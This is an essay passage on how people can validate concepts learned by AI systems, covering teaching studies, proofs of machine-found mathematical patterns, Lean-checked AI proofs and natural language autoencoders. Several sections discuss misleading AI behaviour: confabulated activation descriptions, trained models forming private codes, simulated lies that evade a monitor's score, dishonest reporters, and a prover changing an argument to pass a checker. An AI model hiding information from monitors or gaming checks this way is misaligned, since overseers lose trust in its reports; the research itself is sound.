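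People can also learn false ideas. For centuries, doctors learned to sort patients by the balance of their four humours, and a student could sort a new patient much as the teacher would. Agreement with a teacher shows that the student has learned the teacher's way of sorting, which may be wrong. For example, a person who learned from a network that mistakes snow for wolves could become good at predicting its answers while getting worse at identifying wolves.

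Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand whether to judge answers against the machine's output or against what happens in the world. AlphaZero plays much better than any person, so its moves are probably a reliable guide to good chess, but researchers could check by playing out each position after both the grandmaster's move and AlphaZero's.

A sham lesson would help detect artefacts. The researcher would choose a random direction in the network, find positions that happen to fit it, and teach those positions in the same way as the supposedly real concept. If people improved as much on the sham concept as on the other one, the improvement would come from practice or from exposure to good play. The researcher could run this test without understanding either concept.

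### What a failure to teach means

Ai and colleagues showed that a correct explanation can make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources. A program learned rules for winning the game. Half of the 58 online participants received practice positions with explanations based on those rules, and the other half received only the positions and the right answers.

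The rule for winning in two moves is short. The player makes a move that creates two lines that each need one more piece, and leaves the opponent with none. People who were given this explanation did significantly better than those who practised alone. The rule for winning in three moves builds on that one and has seven parts when written out in full. Both rules are correct, but people who were given the longer one did significantly worse than those who worked things out for themselves.

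Ai and colleagues call the range of rules that help people a cognitive window. A rule falls outside the window if it is too large to learn, or if using it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly. From the written answers, they estimated that the online participants could handle rules with two parts and a group of students could handle four. These estimates come from one small game, and the student group had only 13 people. But teaching the rule failed in this experiment even though everyone could check that it was true, which shows why a failed lesson is poor evidence against an explanation.

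The same rule might succeed with a different lesson. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) argues that people can learn a larger rule if they first learn concepts that it reuses, because they then have less to work out. Learners could also ask questions. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out that Michie's standard seems to assume communication only from the machine to the person. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, which would show them why their ideas don't work.

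The choice of learner matters too. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) treats ultra-strong learning as a central goal for machines that do science and notes that different scientists may need different explanations. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn what lay just beyond it. They would have learned very little from a club player's failure on the same puzzles.

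AI students can help researchers find out why a lesson failed. If an AI student learns from a set of examples and people don't, the examples probably contain something general, and the difficulty lies in how people learn. If neither learns, the supposed concept may be an artefact, or the examples may be poor. Researchers can test thousands of concepts this way, and start each lesson with an identical student that has no memory of earlier lessons.

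But an AI student is a doubtful stand-in for a person. According to the preprint of the chess study, teaching one may differ from teaching people. The earlier AlphaZero shared its teacher's design and part of its training, so it may have found some concepts easy that no person could learn. It also went through its examples up to 50 times while an algorithm adjusted its weights, whereas each grandmaster saw four puzzles per concept. A grandmaster might also have learned some of the 97.6% of candidates that the AI student failed to learn. The filter was a sensible way to save the players' time, but it can't be used to estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

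If able people repeatedly fail to learn a concept from good lessons while AI students succeed, it gradually becomes more likely that the concept is beyond human reach. But Ai and colleagues say that how to examine whether something can't be explained remains an open question. A concept that people can't learn may still pass an intervention or prediction test, so a failure to teach it is a reason to use those tests rather than to reject the concept.

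## Mathematical proof of patterns found by machine learning

People can sometimes validate a pattern without learning to see it, by stating it as a theorem and proving it. A proof covers every case, including those nobody has looked at, and it holds whether or not anyone finds the pattern natural. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) quotes the mathematician David Hilbert's definition from about a hundred years ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". A computer can check such a list line by line without any information about what the statements mean.

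Machine learning can find the pattern, the proof or both. In two well-known cases, one from knot theory and one from number theory, it helped people find a pattern that people then tried to prove.

### The natural slope of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, which are quantities that don't change when someone bends the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature σ, is a whole number closely related to four-dimensional geometry. Others, such as the volume of the space around the knot, come from that space's curved geometry. Only "hyperbolic" knots have this geometry. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, used machine learning to look for unknown relationships between invariants.

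The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants, then used attribution to estimate how much each input contributed to the predictions. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), nearly all the relevant information was in three numbers, and the team confirmed this by training a second network on those three alone.

The three numbers describe a tube around the knot. If someone cuts the surface of the tube open and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot and is an ordinary positive number. The other side, μ, runs once around the tube and is a complex number, which accounts for the other two. A plot of the signature against the real part of μ showed a curved relationship, and this led Davies and colleagues to define a new quantity, the natural slope:

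slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Re stands for the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle. Suppose an ant starts on a loop around the tube and walks straight ahead, at right angles to the loop, until it meets the loop again. The slope is the number of turns around the tube, including fractions of a turn, by which the ant's route differs from the standard route along the knot.

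The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature, as in these two knots:

| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

The first conjecture was that the knot's volume limits the gap between the two. In its simplest form, it says that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

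|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K)

Davies and colleagues found counterexamples to this claim by twisting three strands of a knot around each other. If the strands run in the same direction, q full twists lower the slope by about 9q and twice the signature by about 8q. The gap between them therefore grows by about one with each full twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no constant is large enough to make the claim true.

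The corrected inequality, which they proved, is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ × vol(K) ÷ inj(K)³

The injectivity radius, inj(K), is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Heavy twisting creates such a path, so the permitted gap grows. The proof constructs a surface with the knot as its edge and applies an older theorem for calculating the signature from any such surface. A second version, also proved, needs only the volume, after the slope is corrected for certain short paths.

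The false conjecture shows that successful predictions may not be enough to validate an explanation. In the team's plots, the slope and signature were very highly correlated both for knots with up to 16 crossings and for random knots with 10 to 80. Knots with a very small injectivity radius are rare in practice, so new knots sampled in the same way would probably have supported the false conjecture too. The team had to deal with the exceptions only when they tried to prove the conjecture for every knot.

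But the theorem is about knots, so it doesn't show what the network computed. The network received λ and μ and may have combined them in a messier way unrelated to Re(λ/μ). A researcher would have to intervene on the network to find out. The slope was also never a concept that only a machine had, because people defined it after looking at a plot and could describe it in familiar geometric terms before they proved anything about it.

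### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is a curve with an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1. Number theorists count its solutions "modulo p", keeping only remainders after division by a prime p. Modulo 5, this curve has eight solutions. The Frobenius trace, written aₚ, is p minus this count, so here a₅ = −3. The curve's rank is roughly the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate all the others.

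According to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), the discovery grew out of attempts to use machine learning to predict properties such as rank from a list of these traces. He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov averaged aₚ over many curves of the same rank and plotted the average against p. The averages rose and fell in waves, which the four researchers called murmurations, after the patterns of flocking starlings. One such plot uses 4,328 curves of rank 0 whose conductors lie between 7,500 and 10,000. The conductor is a whole number that roughly measures how complicated a curve is. The waves keep their shape if the conductors and the primes grow by the same factor.

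A network that predicts rank may make little use of these waves. *Murmurations* (2026), an account of the discovery, reports that more sophisticated machine-learning tools also detect them, but that the tools' signals mostly reflect Mestre–Nagao sums, which mathematicians already knew were related to rank. People found a real pattern while studying what a machine could learn, but this isn't evidence of a machine concept.

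Mathematicians needed an exact statement before they could prove anything about the waves. Peter Sarnak proposed looking for a "murmuration density", a formula for the shape that the averages approach. In 2023, Nina Zubrilina proved such a formula for families of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms don't come from one, so her theorem explains waves of the same kind but doesn't settle the original case of elliptic curves.

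*Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) describes murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height, a measure of the size of the numbers in their equations, but adds that the original experiments with conductors remained mysterious. According to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, nobody had proved an explicit density formula for elliptic curves as late as November 2026. Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland had changed the problem to make calculations easier. They also order curves by height, but simple averages then no longer form visible waves, so they have to average each curve's traces over a range of primes before averaging over the curves.

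This change may be right, but the statement mathematicians can prove is no longer quite the pattern they first saw. Somebody has to judge whether the two are versions of the same thing, and a proof can't establish that.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this check is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

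The checker can't tell whether the definitions say what their author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it is stated in Lean for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. A faulty definition that makes a hard theorem easy is more dangerous, because the proof will pass and people may believe that it proves the hard version.

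An expert can easily find such a mistake in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena reports that the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and that nobody had yet claimed to have checked them all carefully. By far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

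That evidence depends on people already believing the theorem. It would be much weaker for a new statement about a concept humans lack, because nobody would know whether to expect a proof.

However, the problem of meaning is smaller in two situations. First, if a machine concept comes with a program that calculates it, the program can serve as the definition. Researchers then have to check only whether the program agrees with what the network computes, and don't need to compare the concept with a vague human idea. Second, unfamiliar definitions are harmless if they appear only in a theorem's proof and not in its statement. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, uses only concepts that mathematicians have had for more than a century. If a theorem is stated correctly and the checker accepts its proof, the theorem holds even if nobody understands the concepts used in the proof.

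Passing the checker also doesn't make a concept worth having. Someone could define a "wug" as any whole number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and prove that the sum of two wugs always leaves a remainder of 6. The proof would be sound, but mathematicians have no use for wugs. A definition is more worth having if it shortens many proofs or connects fields that seemed unrelated. The natural slope connects two such fields and gives information about two older problems, including which three-dimensional spaces can result from cutting out a knot and gluing the space back differently.

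### The AI proofs of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report OpenAI's own breakdown, in which 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Of the 290 results with code, Xena later counted around 38 whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One of these papers proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

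A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI announced a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model had constructed an "exotic" sphere, which has the same overall shape as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one such sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the claim in the papers is that there are infinitely many.

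Even when the formal statement is correct, the explanation that people read may not match the proof that the computer checked. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, came with a written explanation and a proof checked in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two arguments don't correspond. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when the checker accepts the result, so it can change the argument to make it pass. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem by itself, but a successful check is no evidence for the written explanation, which is the part that could teach someone a new concept.

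The best example so far of people understanding what a machine built is the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements that exceed the limit for some ε.

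*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the construction. A square grid consists of the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. These belong to one of the simplest number fields, which are systems that extend the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations. The model used an infinite sequence of increasingly large number fields. Each contains many numbers of size 1, and adding one of these to a point moves it by exactly one unit. The construction takes the points in a bounded piece of a high-dimensional lattice and projects them onto the plane. In the version that the mathematicians worked out explicitly, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still large enough to disprove the conjecture.

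The nine mathematicians shortened, simplified and generalised the proof. They traced its main ingredients to earlier work and identified letting the number fields grow without limit as a new step. After reading the proof, Will Sawin found that a single prime number could replace several that the model had used. Alon and colleagues call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle". Experts recognised the ideas and improved on them, which is good evidence that they understood the construction. It also suggests that the model had combined human concepts in a new way rather than forming a concept that people lack.

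The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in the October release, followed the same pattern. It shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. The number theorist Alexander Dunn described it as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

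On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no traditional paper in English. Independent mathematicians verified it with several different proof checkers. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The proof may depend on a powerful new concept that the checkers can't identify, or it may consist of an enormous number of ordinary steps.

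There is some evidence that AI systems tend to prove results differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by looking at which earlier results each proof cited. The citations in separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in the human proofs, and the human and AI proofs were more likely to differ when they were more complex. People know this material very well, so the study doesn't show that the systems use unfamiliar concepts.

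### Whether a checked proof is enough

Philosophers had a version of this argument over the four-colour theorem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to go through well over a thousand cases, too many to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people have to be able to survey a traditional proof, and nobody could survey this one. He thought mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on an experiment, in which a machine had run and given a certain answer.

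Proof checkers partly address this worry. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a checker could verify, so people no longer had to trust a program written for that one problem. They still have to trust the checker, and that trust is partly empirical, as Tymoczko said. Xena mentions that Lean had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through. Using several independent checkers, as mathematicians did for the Riemann hypothesis, makes an undetected error much less likely.

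Mathematicians' proofs also often have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They still hold that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so they deny that the Lean code is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But if the question is whether the hypothesis is true, it is hard to see why a long argument that a computer has checked completely should count for less than a short one with gaps.

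*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the view of William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, a proof that nobody understands may be correct and still fail to serve the purpose of mathematics.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) quotes a similar statement from a 1994 essay by Thurston and argues that checking is only one stage. Other mathematicians also have to digest a result, connect it to what they know and replace its first proof with the right one. Tao considers the slow work of absorbing results into textbooks the most valuable part, and notes that AI systems learned from theories that people had reworked in this way. The unit distance proof has been through some of these stages, and the Riemann proof has barely started on them.

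In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), Kontorovich sees no value in a database of verified theorems that no human understands. Koberda is more cautious, since an unread theorem might become useful decades later. Koberda also suggests that an AI system might use such theorems to develop technology that benefits people.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who write Lean proofs themselves, take a position between these views in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They accept that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is almost certainly correct because of its Lean version, even though the written proof is "mostly incomprehensible". But a formal check is most useful when the truth is in doubt. They think the 13 million lines of code in which Claude verified Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem.

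That is the situation with an unfamiliar pattern, so there is a strong case for validating it with a checked proof. Thurston's standard is how much people gain from a result, and using it to decide whether a pattern is real would rule out concepts because people don't understand them. But the standard does help in judging whether a concept is worth having, which a proof checker can't determine, because mathematicians usually find that out by trying to use the concept.

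### Beyond mathematics

The method works only where someone can state the claim exactly, which is often possible for software. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists a Microsoft project that uses Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in working products. In such cases, an engineer may not care whether the proof is illuminating, as long as the program meets its specification.

Mathematical proof can partly validate a result in theoretical physics. A forum discussion in the archive of the Lean community (2026) describes a formula about particle interactions that one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, conjectured and another proved after about 12 hours. Such a proof shows that the formula follows from the theory's equations, but experiments are needed to test whether those equations describe nature.

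Go has exact rules, so "Black can force a win from this position" and "Black can force a win from every position with this pattern" are both formal statements. But most positions in the middle of a game have far too many continuations to check, and nobody knows a shorter proof. A useful pattern in Go probably also has exceptions, so to state a theorem about it, we would have to specify how often it works and over which positions. The pattern behind move 37 doesn't yet have a definition that a proof could start from.

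A trained network is also an exact mathematical object, so someone could in principle prove that a rule agrees with one of its features on every possible input. In earlier proofs about networks' accuracy, though, the short proofs gave only weak guarantees. A researcher can define a feature of retinal photographs exactly, as a calculation on the pixels, and a proof checker can verify theorems about that calculation. But no one can prove from axioms that the feature differs between men and women, because that depends on what their eyes are like. Testing that claim still requires photographs of patients.

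## Having AI systems describe and check the concepts

Researchers can't prove anything about a concept until someone has stated what it is, and they can ask an AI system to do that. A copy of the network being studied presumably has the same concepts, so nobody needs to teach it a concept before asking it for a description. The copy can also take an activation as direct input, whereas a person sees only the texts or pictures that produced it. Other AI systems can then check far more of these descriptions than people could.

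In simulation scoring, the language model that writes the labels sees only examples. Newer methods let it read the activation itself.

### From an activation to English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that Anthropic has since used to examine new models before release. Instead of a sum of directions, as in a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, in four steps:

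1. The language model under study (the target model) reads a text, and a program records its activation h at one layer and one token.
2. A copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives h in the place where a word would normally go, along with an instruction to describe it. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads the paragraphs without seeing h and produces an estimate, ĥ.
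4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄, regardless of the description, scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

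This score doesn't require the text in the middle to mean anything, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score went up. The team therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude reads a text up to some point and summarises what a language model would probably be using there to predict the next words. The verbalizer is trained to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor is trained to recover activations from the summaries. The fraction explained is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. A penalty for drifting away from the warm-start style helps to keep the text readable. The descriptions are in good English because the verbalizer was first trained to imitate Claude's guesses, which Claude made from the text without seeing any activations.

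The descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned that language long before the reply began. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

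Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description by intervention. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude tended to end the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the real activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

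The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. In a second test that avoids this problem, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Both tests resemble plug-in evaluation, except that the description goes back into the model as an activation instead of an instruction.

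### False claims in the descriptions

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common this is. They had a language model split descriptions into claims and compare each claim with the text the target model had read. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one example, the text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives three other names, including Kristopher Ellis.

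Yet the descriptions carried a lot of information. A language model that read only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time.

False claims are often close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

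If the reconstructor depends more on true claims than on false ones, further training should make false claims rarer. For Claude, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

Anyone can catch these mistakes by reading the text, but claims about what the model is doing with the text are much harder to check. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may add inferences that aren't in the activation. Anthropic therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

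### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started one autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions and a control in the usual way. After the main training, the first explained 68% of the variance and the control 70%. A language model judged 99.3% of the first one's claims implausible, compared with 92.4% of the control's, and the main training had made the control's claims less plausible. Presumably the reconstructor could work from a few true details or from the general theme of the false ones.

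Denamganaï distinguishes identification (matching a description to the right activation) from discrimination (telling a true description of an activation from a false one). The experiment used one released autoencoder and 40 conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation. In all 320 comparisons, the description of the right conversation produced an activation closer to the real one than the description of another conversation did.

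Another language model then rewrote the descriptions to change a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The originals beat these rivals only 60.2% of the time (over 35 conversations). The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% that guessing would give. The average increase in the reconstruction's error, measured as an angle, shows why:

| Text given to the reconstructor instead of the original | Increase in error |
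|---|---|
| Same description with one claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86° |

Putting the same claims in other words disturbed the reconstruction about thirty times as much as changing one of them.

This test favours the autoencoder because the scorer had the real activation to compare with, which a human reader never does. But it may also be too harsh, because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support 93% of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same target model. If the original claim is false, we have no reason to expect it to beat a false rival, and even a perfect judge of truth would score closer to 50%. A fairer test would change only claims that someone had first checked against the conversation.

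Using a different method, Dingeto (2026) also found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that details matter little. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score can't establish that an explanation is correct, even in principle. They imagine a description with two claims: the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first claim alone. Deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then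 change the score only as much as the new wording happened to change the reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" moved the reconstruction in a direction that changed Claude's behaviour as expected, but they point out that this evidence came from watching what Claude wrote, not from the reconstruction score. They also think the number experiment leaves open what the activation contains. It could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit could have had the same effect on any of these.

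Their argument seems right about the score, but the descriptions can still be useful. They can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by intervention, which is how the developers say they use them. Šekrst and Geld reply that this approach works best where people need it least. Researchers can check a claim about rhymes by steering the model, but if the claim is that a model believes someone is testing it, they have no record of its beliefs to compare with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of this belief tended to become rarer when they made the tests more realistic, but the same would happen with a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts.

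Descriptions of unfamiliar concepts are even harder to check. People know what suspicion is, so they can guess which changes to a test should make a model less suspicious. For a concept humans lack, they would have to base such guesses on the description they were trying to check.

### Attempts to make the descriptions more truthful

Several teams have since tried to fix the method. Lek and colleagues noticed that the reconstructor has to make a single guess, so a true and useful description can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation may point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly says that it points left or right. No single guess is close to both, so the description doesn't improve the expected score. Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise, so it helps to rule out up and down. Across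 three models, Flow-NLA clearly reduced the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted by the text, from 78–84% with the standard method to 61–73%, but that is still most of the claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, let the verbalizer read many layers at once and a summary of earlier activations. They also added a reward from Claude, which compared the claims with the text and with several continuations that the target model might write. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they used it only briefly at the end. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate.

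Claude was told to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, since it couldn't check them. The repair therefore improves the kind of claim people could already check. Because the descriptions have a length limit, this reward may also train the verbalizer to favor checkable claims and leave out the others.

Dingeto changes the target model instead. During training, small additional outputs have to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. On a small language model, a separate probe then ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. Dingeto also simulated an adversary that adds lies to descriptions while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The edits removed about 87% of the score's penalty for lies, but the probe still ranked true claims above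 lies 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a probe on the ordinary model. This protection is useful for facts chosen in advance, but it can't be set up for a concept that no human has yet.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers call the underlying problem eliciting latent knowledge, which Denamganaï traces to a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Suppose researchers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what a model has learned. They can mark its answers only where they know the right answer themselves. On those questions, a reporter that gives what the model has learned and one that predicts what people would believe would both get full marks. Their answers differ only where the model has learned something people don't know, and nobody can mark those answers.

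For example, a reporter for AlphaGo could train on positions where professional players agree about which stones are safe. If someone then asked about move 37, an honest reporter would try to convey the unfamiliar pattern behind it. A reporter that had learned to predict what people would say would give the sort of reason a commentator might give, and its answer would probably sound better. A language model has also had far more practice at this kind of prediction than at reporting on activations.

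This problem applies directly to activation oracles, which are language models that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They are trained on questions whose answers the researchers already know, usually because the answers are in the text that produced the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simply rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. The oracles also made things up with confidence, and their false answers could draw on the wording of the question.

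Natural language autoencoders avoid part of the problem, because the reward in their main training depends on the activation, not on anyone's opinion. If the pattern behind move 37 affected AlphaGo's activations, a verbalizer would in principle get a higher reward for conveying that pattern than for repeating a commentator's reason. But a false description that identified the activation equally well would get the same reward. The warm start also trains the verbalizer to write what another AI system would guess from the text, which is close to what the dishonest reporter does.

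Some evidence suggests that a verbalizer can bring out knowledge that a model doesn't otherwise report. Bazzani and Mossing asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, Qwen did better when it read only the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. The researchers already had the correct answers, so the marking didn't depend on what anyone found plausible. However, people understand all three properties, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them much more accurately from the text alone. The verbalizer brought out knowledge that one small model couldn't express, but the experiment doesn't show that it can bring out knowledge that nobody can express.

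### When a second AI system is an independent check

Agreement between two AI systems is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If two systems each miss 10% of false descriptions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of false descriptions will get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% will get past both, the same as with one system.

Systems that train together can develop shared mistakes. Dingeto trained verbalizers and reconstructors on short texts built from templates, so every fact in the texts was known. In all five runs of standard training, the pair developed a private code, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. The new reconstructor still depended on the true claims, but it depended on the coded wording in only 8% to 23% of cases, compared with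 53% to 89% for the original. Swapping the reconstructor is a good test for such codes, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the descriptions.

Released autoencoders show less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions and got a similar result, although about one rewrite in twenty did serious damage.

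Systems that train separately may still have too much in common. Denamganaï cites a finding by Li and colleagues that verbalizers' descriptions often reflect their own knowledge rather than the target model's. The two are especially hard to tell apart when the verbalizer began as a copy of the target model. A copy probably has the target's concepts, which makes it a good choice for writing descriptions but a poor one for checking them. A model from another company would be more independent but less likely to have the concept. It would also have learned from much the same human writing, so it might approve an explanation because people would find it natural.

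Where a checker's answer comes from matters more than which system does the checking. Šekrst and Geld want checks that the verbalizer's training could never have adapted to. A language model can use a description to predict what an ablation will do, then run the ablation. The answer then comes from the target model, whereas a judgment that the description is plausible is only the checker's opinion. AI-written proofs that pass a proof checker are trustworthy for a similar reason. But the system checking a description still chooses the experiments, and if it has the same blind spots as the verbalizer, it might run only experiments that the description was bound to pass.

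Šekrst and Geld also suggest reporting claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and labeling the second kind as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They would also publish the error rate for claims that can be checked, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for those that can't. That seems sensible, though they admit that nobody knows whether the two rates are similar.

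### From familiar concepts to unfamiliar ones

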